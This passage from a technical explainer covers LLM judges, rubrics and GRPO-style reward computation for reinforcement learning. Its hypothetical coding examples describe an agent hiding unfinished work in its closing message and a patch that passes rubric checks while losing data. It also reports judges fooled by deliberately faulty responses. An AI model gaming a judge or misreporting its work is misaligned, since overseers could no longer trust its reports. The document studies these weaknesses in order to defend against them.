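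Unlike voting, a filter can let a correct minority of judgements decide the result. Liu and colleagues trained a second, scalar model, called a meta reward model, to predict whether a judgement by DeepSeek-GRM is correct. It reads the principles and critique and returns a score. Adding up only the better-scoring half of the 32 judgements raised the average from 71.0% to 72.8%. In the example with the misleading closing messages, such a filter could drop the judgements that relied on the message. It could also miss them, since Liu and colleagues built it from the same Gemma model as the judge.

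Repeated judging can still be a reasonable alternative to a larger judge. On RewardBench, 32 votes from the 27B judge roughly matched one judgement from a 671B model with the same kind of training, and the filter did better than both with only eight judgements. To make errors more independent, a trainer could instead combine judges from different developers or add another kind of evidence, such as a test that opens the exported spreadsheet.

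### Right verdicts for bad reasons

In all four projects, the reward in reinforcement learning depends on the judge's scores or verdict, not on its critique. In one example that Chen, Li and colleagues present as a success, their judge compares two answers about the symptoms of sickle cell disease. It makes accuracy the most important criterion and chooses the answer that people preferred, giving as one reason that the other answer lists vision loss, which it calls untypical of the disease. Sickle cell disease can damage the retina and cause vision loss, so this criticism is doubtful at best. The judgement would still have earned the full +1 in training, because the verdict matched people's preference.

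A judge can often guess the better of two responses, whereas in maths few wrong methods lead to the right number. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often judges' correct verdicts came with flawed critiques. They used HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people explained their preferences in writing, and counted a critique as flawed if it didn't match the main points of the human one. The critique was flawed for 26% of correct verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% from a 7B version of RM-R1.

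These figures may be too high, because a judge can make a valid point that the human reviewer missed. They also rely on Gemini 2.5 Pro to compare the judge's critiques with the human ones. Wang, Wang and colleagues checked this method on 49 hand-labelled examples, and it agreed with the labels 92% of the time. When Gemini assessed the critiques without seeing the human one, agreement fell to 73%, and for the smaller GPT-5 mini it fell from 86% to 49%. A language model that checks another model's critiques therefore seems to need a human critique to compare them with.

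Wang, Wang and colleagues added this comparison to the reward. A wrong verdict earns 0, however good the critique. A correct verdict earns 1, plus a bonus of up to 1 if the critique matches the human one well enough. Because few datasets include written human feedback, they also trained a meta reward model to predict the bonus for comparisons that lack such feedback. They kept updating this model while the judge trained, because its accuracy otherwise declined as the judge's critiques changed.

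With this reward, a 7B judge was more accurate on all of the paper's seven benchmarks than one trained on verdicts alone. The paper reports that average accuracy rose from 61.6% to 64.8%, but the new judge's seven scores in its table average 63.4%, so the gain is about 2 points instead of 3. The new judge's critiques used words such as "incorrect" and "unusable" more often, while the other judge relied more on general praise such as "clear" and "comprehensive". The first kind of critique is more useful to someone trying to find out why a patch scored badly.

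Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, trained a judge that writes a list of criteria, decides which response is better on each one or calls a tie, and then gives a final verdict. A judge that has settled on one response can award it every criterion. To discourage this, they trained a separate model, called a probe, to compare two responses on a single criterion without seeing the other criteria or the final verdict. The judge earns a reward for agreeing with the probe. If the judge awards all three of its criteria to response A, while the probe gives one to A, one to B and calls the third a tie, the judge gets a third of that reward.

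They also used reference rubrics to improve the choice of criteria. During training, the judge rates the probability of its own judgement with and without a good reference rubric, and learns from the difference. After training, it needs neither the rubrics nor this comparison.

Rewarding only the final verdict had made the intermediate judgements worse:

| Training | Correct final verdict | Correct verdict on single criteria | Criteria consistent with human feedback |
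|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 72.8% | 58.6% | 30.2% |
| With reinforcement learning on final verdicts | 74.9% | 54.3% | 27.4% |
| With the probe and reference rubrics as well | 76.7% | 65.8% | 35.3% |

Another language model turned the human feedback into reference criteria and checked the judgements against them, so the exact figures depend on that model too. The direction of the change is still striking, because a trainer who tracked only final verdicts would have seen steady improvement. Chen, Zhao and colleagues tested only 4B and 8B judges from one model family, and larger judges may not lose as much.

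Better intermediate judgements improved accuracy only slightly on standard benchmarks. The 4B judge averaged 79.7% on RewardBench and RM-Bench, compared with 78.3% when trained on final verdicts alone. Supervising critiques is easier to justify when trainers want to use the critiques themselves, for example to find out which fault made a patch lose its reward.

### What benchmark accuracy predicts

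Benchmark accuracy matters to trainers only if a more accurate judge also produces a better policy. An early study, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), reports that among the top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse policies after RLHF.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test with 1,865 prompts, most of them questions from real users that earlier benchmarks had not used. In most of the test, the reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. Models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench. In mid-2025, the best was a scalar model with only 8 billion parameters, which scored 84.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted as a judge, scored 79.5% overall but did much better on the maths questions, with 89.8% against the scalar model's 77.6%.

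One part of the test uses questions with several correct answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. A good reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one. The gap between right and wrong answers should also be larger than the differences among the right ones, which ordinary accuracy doesn't measure. If "red" scores well above "green", training will push the policy towards "red" for no good reason.

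Malik and colleagues found that scores on their benchmark predicted performance well when a reward model chose the best of several finished answers, which is almost the same task as the benchmark. The scores were useful but less reliable for reinforcement learning, because the best reward model also depended on the policy being trained. Policies could do significantly worse when the reward model came from a different family of models, so choosing the top model on the leaderboard could be a mistake. This complicates the case for using another developer's judge to get more independent errors.

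Judges with similar benchmark scores can also perform very differently in use. Wang, Wang and colleagues trained one 7B judge with human critiques and another on verdicts alone, and the two scored 57.6% and 54.4% on RewardBench 2. They used each judge to choose among eight solutions to short programming problems. The critique-trained judge chose correctly 86.0% of the time and the verdict-only judge 75.0%, while the policy was right 77.1% of the time without a judge. The verdict-only judge also did worse when choosing among eight solutions than between two. They also used each judge as the reward in a short training run, and had other language models compare the resulting policies' answers. The policy trained with the critique-trained judge won 52.3% of those comparisons and lost 39.4%.

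The benchmark scores are even less informative for coding agents, because none of the six parts of RewardBench 2 tests code or tool use. *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents* (2026) describes reasoning reward models for agents as still under-explored. RewardBench 2's responses also come mostly from 20 different models, and some were made deliberately wrong, so their differences in quality may be easier to see than those among eight attempts by one policy. A judge could do well on the benchmark and still give almost random rewards to eight similar patches. Before a training run, trainers could learn more by having experienced developers rank a few hundred rollouts from the policy to be trained and checking how often the judge agrees with them.

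## Rubrics: writing down what counts as good

A rubric is a list of explicit criteria for judging a response, usually with a weight for each one. DeepSeek-GRM, the judge from the previous section, generates new criteria for each judgment. With a rubric, someone writes the criteria in advance, and the judge applies the same list to all eight rollouts on a bug.

A rubric states what counts as good for one task or subject. An instruction such as "rate this patch from 1 to 10" leaves the judge to decide what matters. A constitution states what matters, but its principles, such as honesty, apply to every task. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) treats constitutions and rubrics as the same thing at different levels of detail. A unit test is narrower than a rubric and can serve as one item in it. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues,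 2025) points out that a reward based only on passing the tests is a rubric with a single item.

### Weights and hard requirements

If the judge answers yes or no to each criterion, the usual reward is the share of the total weight that the rollout earns:

r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here w is a criterion's weight, and c is 1 if the rollout meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. Dividing by the total weight keeps the rewards for long and short rubrics on the same scale. The table applies a small rubric to two attempts at the export bug, both of which leave part of the work undone:

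| Criterion | Weight | Rollout A | Rollout B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent ran the tests | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| It left unrelated files alone | 3 | Yes | No |
| It reported any unfinished work | 2 | No | Yes |
| **Reward as a weighted average** | | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| **Reward if honest reporting is a hard requirement** | | 0 | 0.7 |

The weighted average gives rollout A a higher score than rollout B, even though A hides unfinished work. A tidy patch adds 3 points and an honest report only 2, so an agent can raise its score by giving up honesty for tidiness. If trainers raised the weight of honest reporting to 4, B would score 0.75 and A 0.67. But A would still beat an honest, tidy rollout that skipped the tests, which would score 0.58.

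A hard requirement rules out such trades, because a rollout that fails it gets 0 however well it does on everything else. But it also makes the judge's mistakes more harmful. If the judge overlooks the admission in rollout B's closing message, the reward falls from 0.7 to 0, whereas the weighted average would fall only to 0.5. The policy also learns nothing from a bug if all eight rollouts fail the requirement.

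### Training with rubrics

Gunjal and colleagues tested whether a rubric gives a better reward than asking a judge for a score. They had GPT-4o and o3-mini write rubrics for about 40,000 questions in medicine and science, using a reference answer to each question. The rubrics had 7.5 items on average. The model that wrote each rubric labelled its items as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid, and the researchers weighted these 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. They then trained a 7B policy, which made 16 attempts at each question, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

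In one version, the judge checked each item and a program calculated the weighted average. In another, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single score from 1 to 10. The single score worked best overall. It beat a judge without a rubric by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, which uses physicians' rubrics to grade answers in medical conversations, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as whether the response was concise, did worse because it missed what each question required.

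Another experiment helps to separate the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer. The researchers trained policies on 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested them on 1,000 others:

| What the judge received besides the question and response | Policy's score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
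| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A physicians' rubric | 34.8% |

A reference answer and a rubric each added about 8 points, and a rubric based on a reference answer added 12. Gunjal and colleagues write that even the weakest rubric method did significantly better than the reference answer, but the difference in their table is only 0.3 points. The model-written rubrics did about as well as the physicians', which should have had an advantage because the test also uses physicians' rubrics.

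The exact weights seem to have mattered little. In a related comparison, removing the importance labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, while keeping only the essential items lowered it to 34.9%. Rubrics helped small judges most, perhaps because checking a list is easier than working out what a good medical answer needs.

A rubric can also repeat a mistake from the question. One example question in the paper is about how "immulcifiers", apparently a garbled form of "emulsifiers", affect solubility. Its rubric gives a weight of 4 to explaining how immulcifiers work and a weight of 5 to answering the main question correctly. A response that said the word doesn't exist could lose those 4 points.

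### Who writes the criteria

Experts can write rubrics, but their time is scarce. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) used about 100 graded examples to train an agent that rewrites questions for a search tool. Experts scored each rewrite 0, 1 or 2 depending on whether the documents it found answered the question, and explained their scores. The researchers turned these explanations into four weighted criteria, such as whether the rewrite kept the names and numbers in the question.

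Before training, they checked a judge's rubric scores against the experts' grades. The check used the same examples that the criteria came from, so it is weaker evidence of how the rubric works on new questions.

The full reward combined the rubric with an automatic score for the search results. It gave at least two different scores in 44% of groups of eight attempts, compared with 6.5% for a pass-or-fail reward, so the policy could learn from many more questions. Recall, a measure of how well the search found the right documents, rose by up to 6%.

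A model can also learn to write rubrics. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), a model learned to do this through reinforcement learning on human preferences. A research agent trained with its rubrics wrote reports that scored higher on every dimension of the benchmark than those of agents trained with GPT-5's rubrics or with general criteria written by people.

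*Writer-R1* (2026) describes a 4B model trained to write rubrics on 19,000 examples from a larger model. When DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp revised its writing using the small model's criteria, the results scored 0.864, compared with 0.838 using human-curated criteria. This experiment used the rubrics to guide revision, and a rubric that helps with revision won't necessarily work as a reward.

The policy can also be the judge. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters, describes this approach for tasks that are hard to check automatically. The developers dropped scalar reward models and prepared training data with rubrics. The policy scores rollouts using these rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves its judging along with its other skills. According to the report, this makes the scoring highly robust and requires only a small set of human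 annotations, but its account of the method gives no figures for either claim.

This approach lets the judge improve as the policy does. But if the policy fails to detect that its patch loses data, it may also miss the loss when it judges the patch, unless the rubric mentions data loss. The judge also changes during training, so the average reward could rise because the rollouts are better or because the judge gives higher scores to work of the same quality. Trainers could distinguish these by using a fixed judge to score samples from different stages of training.

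### Combining programs and judges

Some tasks have requirements that a program can check and others that need a judge. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions about images, such as how many objects a photo shows. When a criterion has a definite answer, a language model extracts the relevant value from the response and a program compares it with the correct one. The language model doesn't see the correct value, so it can't copy it by mistake.

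For other criteria, a judge gives a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. The judge doesn't see the image, because if it did, it might work out the answer itself and give credit to a response that never stated it.

Several leading models propose criteria for each question, and a merging step keeps those that most of the models agree on. Each criterion is either essential or additional. A response gets no reward if it fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two, even if it meets the additional criteria.

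The program also spreads out the scores within each group, because a response with one mistake and a response with ten might otherwise both score above 0.9. It stretches the scores to a range of 0.5 to 1 if every response passes a threshold, 0 to 0.5 if none does, and 0 to 1 if only some do.

Together, these rules can deny a response any reward because of a small difference in scores. If a response scores 0.97 on each of two essential criteria and another response in its group scores 0.98 on both, the first counts as only partly meeting them and gets no reward. If every response in the group had scored 0.97, it would have counted as fully meeting both.

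Yu and colleagues trained the judge before using it. Several leading models scored sample responses, and the researchers kept the median score for each criterion. If three models gave 0, 1 and 1, the median would be 1 and the 0 would have no effect. The judge earned one reward for output in the right format and another for extracting the right values and giving the right scores. Its written reasoning did not affect the reward, so this judge could also learn to reach the right verdict for bad reasons.

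The untrained judge matched the labels on 71.7% of criteria. Fine-tuning on the labels raised this to 94.3%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 95.0%. Other models wrote the labels, so these figures measure agreement with those models, which may share some mistakes.

The researchers also tested the judge on 1,000 deliberately faulty responses. Showing the judge the correct values hardly changed its accuracy on ordinary responses, but made it give undeserved credit to faulty ones more often. The rate rose from 11.5% to 15.7% on responses with no final answer, and from 18.0% to 22.4% on responses designed to fool the judge. A test on ordinary responses alone would have missed this weakness, which a policy could learn to exploit.

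The new reward improved the policy's average score on 15 benchmarks for all three training sets:

| Training set | Checking final answers only | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| ViRL | 76.4% | 77.7% |
| OpenMMR | 76.4% | 78.1% |
| DeepVision | 77.4% | 78.2% |

The model had scored 73.5% before this training. Yu and colleagues write that the rubric reward's advantage was smallest on OpenMMR, but their table shows it was largest there. For both methods, they chose the checkpoint, out of ten, that scored best on the same 15 benchmarks. This probably makes all the scores somewhat too high, but it doesn't obviously favour either reward.

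### Equal weights, unequal influence

Weights don't fully determine how much each criterion counts. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies judges that score each criterion by how much more probable "Yes" is than "No". Such a judge may be very confident that the tests ran, because the record shows it, but less sure that the closing message mentions all the unfinished work.

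The paper defines a criterion's reward gain as the judge's average score on that criterion for responses that meet it, minus the average for responses that don't. The criterion's effective weight is its assigned weight multiplied by this gain. Suppose the judge's score for running the tests is 0.9 higher on average when the agent ran them, but its score for reporting unfinished work is only 0.3 higher when the agent reported it. If the assigned weights are 5 and 2, the effective weights are 4.5 and 0.6. Running the tests counts 7.5 times as much as honest reporting, although the trainers intended it to count 2.5 times as much.

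Rescaling the scores so that every criterion has the same gain made the rankings worse when Fan and colleagues tried it with Mistral-7B as the judge, even though they used the correct labels to calculate the gains. The share of groups in perfect order fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another. Part of the reason is that dividing by a small gain magnifies the judge's errors on that criterion. In the coding example, rescaling would multiply the scores for honest reporting, including any errors in them, by 3.3.

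Unequal gains can also help if the better response meets the criteria with the largest gains. On the first dataset, the judge correctly ranked 99% of pairs when the imbalance favoured the better response, but only 86% when it favoured the worse one.

Fan and colleagues therefore limit extreme scores instead of equalising the gains. For each group of responses, a program splits all the criterion scores into a low and a high cluster and finds the median of each. It then moves any score outside the range between the two medians to the nearer median, which limits how much one extreme score can outweigh several smaller differences.

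This raised the share of groups in perfect order to 77.2% and 16.1%. Replacing the judge with the larger Qwen3.6-27B, without limiting the scores, raised the share to 84.9% and 37.0%. On this evidence, trainers with a weak judge would gain more from a better judge than from a better way of adding up its scores.

Limiting the scores made a larger difference in training. A small policy scored 43.3 out of 100 on a writing benchmark before training. Averaged over three runs, it scored 45.8 after training on the original scores and 52.2 after training on the limited scores.

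Even sensible importance weights can make rankings worse. Fan and colleagues made ten comparisons between a benchmark's official weights and equal weights. The official weights lowered the share of perfect rankings in four of them and made no difference in two. This fits the earlier result from medicine, where removing the importance labels did no harm.

### Criteria that nobody thought of

The patch that catches every error and writes an empty row could earn a perfect 1.0 on the example rubric. The agent may have run the tests, left unrelated files alone and accurately described what it changed, and the rubric doesn't require the order's data to reach the spreadsheet.

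A rubric's author can't foresee every way a response might go wrong. In the medical experiment, removing the pitfall items left the score unchanged at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that models struggle to write useful pitfall items because this requires predicting a policy's most common or serious mistakes.

Rubrics can make a judge less accurate. In *Beyond Rubrics*, Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026) had models write a rubric for each query before a judge compared the responses. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 57.0% to 50.6% when it used its own rubrics. The accuracy of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a stronger judge, barely changed, from 68.3% to 68.7%.

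The researchers then had DeepSeek-V4-Flash classify a sample of Qwen3-8B's failures. Missing criteria accounted for 34.2%, and misaligned or overly rigid criteria for another 24.1%. The model had written the rubrics from the query alone, so it had no information about which differences between the responses would matter.

One reply to this objection is to revise the rubric after seeing some responses. In *Rubrics on Trial* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash proposes a rubric, writes and edits responses, and compares them in pairs to improve the rubric. It repeats this for up to ten rounds, stopping early if the rubric hasn't changed for five. This process might reveal the empty-row patch if one of the responses contained it. But the rubric stays fixed during training, so it won't be updated to cover a shortcut that the policy discovers later.

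Other methods keep revising the criteria during training. Shan and Shao describe one called EvoLM, which builds pairs of better and worse responses from the policy's own output and favours rubrics that help a fixed judge tell the better response from the worse. They warn that updating the rubric and the policy together can cause feedback loops and make the criteria drift. Changing the rubric also makes progress harder to measure, because a reward of 0.8 late in training may not mean the same thing as it did at the start.

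Another reply is to give the judge an evaluation skill, which is Yue and colleagues' term for a reusable guide to a whole subject. Besides criteria, the guide can include a procedure, such as what to check first and how to handle a tie. For each subject, they start with 100 comparisons with known correct answers. A language model studies a judge's attempts at these comparisons and writes five different procedures. The method keeps the two that make the judge most accurate, along with a merged version. The model then adds principles to these procedures, and the method selects the guide that makes the judge most accurate.

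These skills raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 57.0% to 70.5%, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's from 68.3% to 86.8%. Some of the improvement may come from learning the benchmark's conventions, because the 100 examples and the test questions both came from RewardBench 2. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy on safety questions rose from 68.0% to 96.4%, which might largely reflect learning which answers count as acceptable in this benchmark.

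In the medical experiments, criteria written for each question worked better than general ones, but Yue and colleagues found the reverse. This is probably because the guidance that worked better in each study drew on better information. The medical rubrics came from reference answers, and Yue and colleagues' evaluation skills came from 100 comparisons with known answers. The rubrics that performed badly in their study came only from the query.

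A coding team could use both kinds of guidance. A skill based on past reviews might include a check that a fix preserves the user's data. A rubric based on the maintainers' own fix could add the requirement that an order without an address still appear in the spreadsheet with all its other details.

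## From a judge's verdict to a parameter update

Even when a judge applies a rubric carefully, the training program usually receives only one number for each rollout. The program uses these numbers to update billions of parameters, and the update method determines how much harm a wrong score can do.

### The policy gradient

Training tries to raise the expected reward. This is the average reward over every rollout the policy might produce, weighted by how likely each one is:

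J(θ) = Σ p(τ) R(τ)

Here θ stands for the policy's parameters, τ for a rollout, p(τ) for its probability and R(τ) for its reward. The program needs the gradient of J, written ∇J, which is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises J fastest. It can't calculate the sum directly, because there are far too many possible rollouts. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, set out the standard solution, which uses the identity ∇p = p × ∇log p:

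∇J(θ) = average over sampled rollouts of R(τ) × ∇log p(τ)

This is the policy gradient, and the program can estimate it by running the agent a few times. The probability of a rollout depends on the policy's tokens and the tools' results, but the parameters don't affect how a tool, such as a test suite, responds to a given command. The terms for the tools' results therefore drop out of the gradient, and the program needs only the probabilities of the policy's own tokens.

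Suppose the policy makes a single choice on the export bug. It handles the missing address properly 30% of the time, for a reward of 0.9, and writes an empty row 70% of the time, for a reward of 0.3. A single parameter θ sets the probability of the proper fix, p = sigmoid(θ), so a higher θ makes that fix more likely.

| Sampled patch | Probability | Reward | ∇log p | Reward × ∇log p | (Reward − 0.48) × ∇log p |
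|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proper fix | 0.3 | 0.9 | +0.7 | +0.630 | +0.294 |
| Empty row | 0.7 | 0.3 | −0.3 | −0.090 | +0.054 |
| Weighted average | | 0.48 | 0 | +0.126 | +0.126 |

Without a baseline, sampling the empty-row patch lowers θ and makes that patch more likely, because its reward is above zero. Updates reliably raise θ only when averaged over many samples. The last column shows the updates after subtracting a baseline from the reward, here the policy's average reward of 0.48. Either sample now raises θ. The average update is still 0.126, but the standard deviation of a single estimate falls from 0.33 to 0.11.

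Subtracting a baseline from the reward doesn't change the average update, because the average of ∇log p, weighted by p, is always zero. It is zero because probabilities add up to 1, so making one choice more likely makes others less likely by the same total amount. The reward minus the baseline is the rollout's advantage, which is positive if the rollout did better than the policy usually does on that task and negative if it did worse.

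### Group relative policy optimisation

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual algorithm in early RLHF, trains an extra model to predict the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) points out that this model is typically about as large as the policy, which makes it expensive. The paper introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which instead uses the average reward of a group of rollouts on the same task, as in the training cycle described earlier. It also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards:

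A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

Suppose a judge scores four rollouts 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.21. Now suppose the judge believes a false closing message and gives the last rollout 0.9 instead of 0.3. The mean rises to 0.75 and the standard deviation falls to 0.15:

| Rollout | Correct score | Advantage | Score with one error | Advantage |
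|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.9 | +1.41 | 0.9 | +1 |
| Acceptable | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | −1 |
| Acceptable | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | −1 |
| Bad | 0.3 | −1.41 | 0.9 | +1 |

One scoring error makes the bad rollout more likely and the two acceptable ones less likely, even though the acceptable ones' scores haven't changed. Dividing by the standard deviation makes this worse. With the error, the differences from the mean are only ±0.15, half the largest differences when the group is scored correctly, but the division scales them up to ±1.

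The group average includes the rollout's own reward, which slightly shrinks its advantage. Lambert describes a variant that uses the average of the other rollouts' rewards instead, which keeps the gradient estimate unbiased. With eight rollouts, this change multiplies each reward's difference from the group average by 8/7.

GRPO then gives each token in a rollout the same advantage, including tokens in steps that had nothing to do with the score. It maximises the following quantity, which it averages over the tokens in each rollout and then over the rollouts:

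min[ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A] − βD

The ratio ρ is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated the rollout. It corrects for changes in the policy when trainers make several updates from the same rollouts. Clipping limits how far those updates push the probability. If ε is 0.2 and the token's probability was 10%, a positive advantage stops pushing it up once it reaches 12%, and a negative advantage stops pushing it down once it reaches 8%. Taking the minimum keeps the push in place when the probability has moved in the wrong direction. *DeepSeekMath* made only one update per set of rollouts, so the ratio was exactly 1 and clipping had no effect.

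D penalises drift from a reference model, usually the policy as it was before reinforcement learning:

D = π_ref/π − ln(π_ref/π) − 1

Here π and π_ref are the token's probabilities under the current policy and the reference model. D is zero when they are equal and positive otherwise. If training doubles a token's probability, D is 0.5 + 0.69 − 1, or about 0.19. With *DeepSeekMath*'s β of 0.04, the penalty is about 0.008. Lambert writes that many recent training runs for reasoning omit this penalty. Keeping it makes more sense when a judge supplies the reward, because a policy that drifts far enough from the reference model may find answers that the judge overrates.

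Averaging over the tokens in each rollout also means that each token in an agent's bad 10,000-token rollout is penalized a tenth as much as each token in an equally bad 1,000-token rollout. Lambert notes that dividing by length is common practice and isn't part of the formal derivation.

### Good rankings, poor rewards

A judge can be good at telling which of two responses is better and still provide a poor reward. In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained 3B scalar and generative reward models on the same human preferences. The generative model was clearly better at picking the preferred response on two benchmarks, but 8B policies trained with each reward performed almost the same. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares a policy's answers with those of an older GPT-4 model, the policy trained with the generative reward won 31.4% of comparisons and the one trained with the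 scalar reward won 30.5%.

The generative reward in that experiment was the probability of the judge's verdict word. When a judge reasons first, the reasoning usually settles the verdict, so the probability is close to 0 or 1. In a separate test with a judge that scored single responses, Wang, Zhu and colleagues found that 42.3% of probabilities were below 0.1, 46.0% were above 0.9 and only 11.7% were in between. Four good patches might therefore score 0.99, 0.98, 0.98 and 0.97. These scores give the same advantages as 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3, even though the small differences among the first four might mean nothing.

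Whole-number scores cause a similar problem. If a judge gives all eight rollouts 8 out of 10, the policy learns nothing from that bug. If it gives one rollout a 9, that rollout gets an advantage of +2.65 and the others get −0.38. One success and seven complete failures would produce the same advantages. *Navigate the Unknown* (2025) notes that ties are also common on hard tasks with pass-or-fail rewards, where most rollouts score 0.

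Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe in *ArenaRL* how the problem can grow during training. They trained agents to plan trips and write research reports, using tools such as search. As a policy improves, its rollouts become more alike, and the judge's scores may all fall between 0.8 and 0.9. In one example from training, they had the judge score the same rollouts repeatedly, and its scores for a single rollout varied about as much as its scores for different rollouts. Dividing by the small standard deviation of the scores then magnifies this noise along with any real differences.

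Judges may also use their scale differently from one task to the next. Suppose a judge gives scores around 0.9 on an easy bug and around 0.4 on a hard one. With a baseline of 0.65 for both bugs, training would reinforce even poor work on the easy bug and discourage even good work on the hard one. GRPO avoids this by comparing rollouts only with others on the same bug. But it also gives equal influence to bugs where the judge can barely tell the rollouts apart and bugs where the differences are obvious.

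### Turning comparisons into numbers

A judge that compares rollouts directly doesn't need a stable scale, but the program must still convert its verdicts into rewards. A simple way is to reward each rollout with its win rate against all the others in its group. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026), a method for training models on long-form writing, uses this reward as one of its baselines. The number of judgements grows roughly with the square of the group size. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers to each question, and comparing every pair would take 2,016 judgements, or 4,032 if the judge saw each pair in both orders.

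Comparing each rollout with only a few others takes less compute, but *Think Before You Score* (2026) points out that the reward then depends on which others are chosen. A mediocre patch looks good if the patches it is compared with all crash. The paper therefore uses comparisons to help train its judge, but the judge scores responses one at a time when it supplies rewards. *IRPM* (2026) also proposes a judge that scores single responses, to avoid the computation needed to compare every pair.

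Zhang, Chen and colleagues instead borrowed formats from sports tournaments. In the one they chose, the policy first produces a reference rollout by always picking its most probable next token. The judge compares each of the other rollouts with this reference, which gives a rough order, and the program uses that order to arrange a knockout tournament so that strong rollouts don't meet too early. The judge sees every pair in both orders. These are the results for some of the formats with groups of eight:

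| Format | Comparisons per group | Win rate on travel planning |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 28 | 32.9% |
| Knockout, seeded by the reference | 14 | 32.5% |
| Double elimination, random start | 14 | 30.2% |
| Comparison with the reference only | 7 | 27.8% |

The win rates are measured against plans from a strong commercial model, and the policy scored 16.4% before reinforcement learning. The test has only 250 tasks, so differences of a few points could be due to chance. Even so, the seeded knockout seems to work nearly as well as judging every pair.

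The program converts a rollout's final rank into a reward of 1 − rank / (N − 1), where N is the number of rollouts and the best has rank 0. Ranking removes ties, so the rewards always differ, but it discards the size of the differences between rollouts. In a group of eight, the best rollout always gets an advantage of +1.53 and the worst −1.53, even if all eight patches are equally good and their order comes only from noise in the judge's verdicts.

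In the main comparison, agents trained with this method won 41.8% of travel-planning comparisons, while agents trained with ordinary GRPO and single scores won 16.4%. Ranking may not account for all of this gain, because the tournament judge read the agent's reasoning and tool calls, while the judge for ordinary GRPO read only the final answer.

### Ranking against anchors

Ranking-based reward construction (RRC) also replaces the judge's probabilities with counts of wins. Wang, Zhu and colleagues describe two versions. In self-competitive ranking, the judge compares every pair of rollouts in a group. In anchor-guided ranking, it compares each rollout with a fixed set of responses, called anchors, that a reference policy generated before training.

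The anchor-guided version works as follows:

1. The current policy produces m responses to a prompt.
2. The judge compares each response with each of the n anchors for that prompt. The program puts the response first or second at random, to limit position bias.
3. If the trainers use voting, the judge repeats each comparison, say eight times, and the majority decides.
4. Each response earns a reward of α times the number of anchors it beats, with α set to 0.1.
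5. GRPO converts the rewards into advantages.

Suppose the reference policy has written eight patches for the export bug, and four new patches beat seven, five, five and two of them, respectively. The new patches get rewards of 0.7, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2, and their advantages are about +1.26, +0.14, +0.14 and −1.54. Two patches can get the same reward, and a larger difference in wins gives a larger difference in rewards.

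The self-competitive version needs an extra step because a judge's verdicts can contradict each other. Suppose the judge compares each pair of patches eight times and prefers A to B by 8 votes to 0, B to C by 6 to 2, and C to A by 5 to 3. Each patch has one win, so the three would tie. The program accepts the results with the largest margins first and discards any that would complete a cycle. It keeps A over B and B over C, drops C over A, and gives A two wins, B one and C none. Removing this step lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score by 0.6 points with a 3B judge and 1.9 points with an 8B judge.

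The algorithm for the self-competitive version ends with a complete order and rewards each response by how many others it outranks. Its rewards are therefore always evenly spaced, as in the tournament, although Wang, Zhu and colleagues say that both versions make reward gaps reflect differences in quality. Only the anchors preserve some information about how large those differences are.

The main experiment trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 prompts with eight responses per prompt and eight anchors. The table shows the results with 8B judges, for a policy that reasons before it answers. WildBench scores answers to real users' requests out of 100, and MATH-500 tests mathematics:

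| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | WildBench | MATH-500 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 27.4% | 46.6 | 38.8% | |
| Scalar reward model | 33.2% | 49.8 | 42.0% | 8.2 hours |
| Probability of the verdict word | 35.8% | 48.3 | 41.2% | 10.5 hours |
| Self-competitive ranking | 38.7% | 56.6 | 46.4% | 13.2 hours |
| Anchor-guided ranking | 39.4% | 58.1 | 47.8% | 10.6 hours |
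| Self-competitive, eight votes | 40.0% | 57.8 | 47.4% | 15.2 hours |
| Anchor-guided, eight votes | 41.3% | 59.8 | 48.6% | 11.8 hours |

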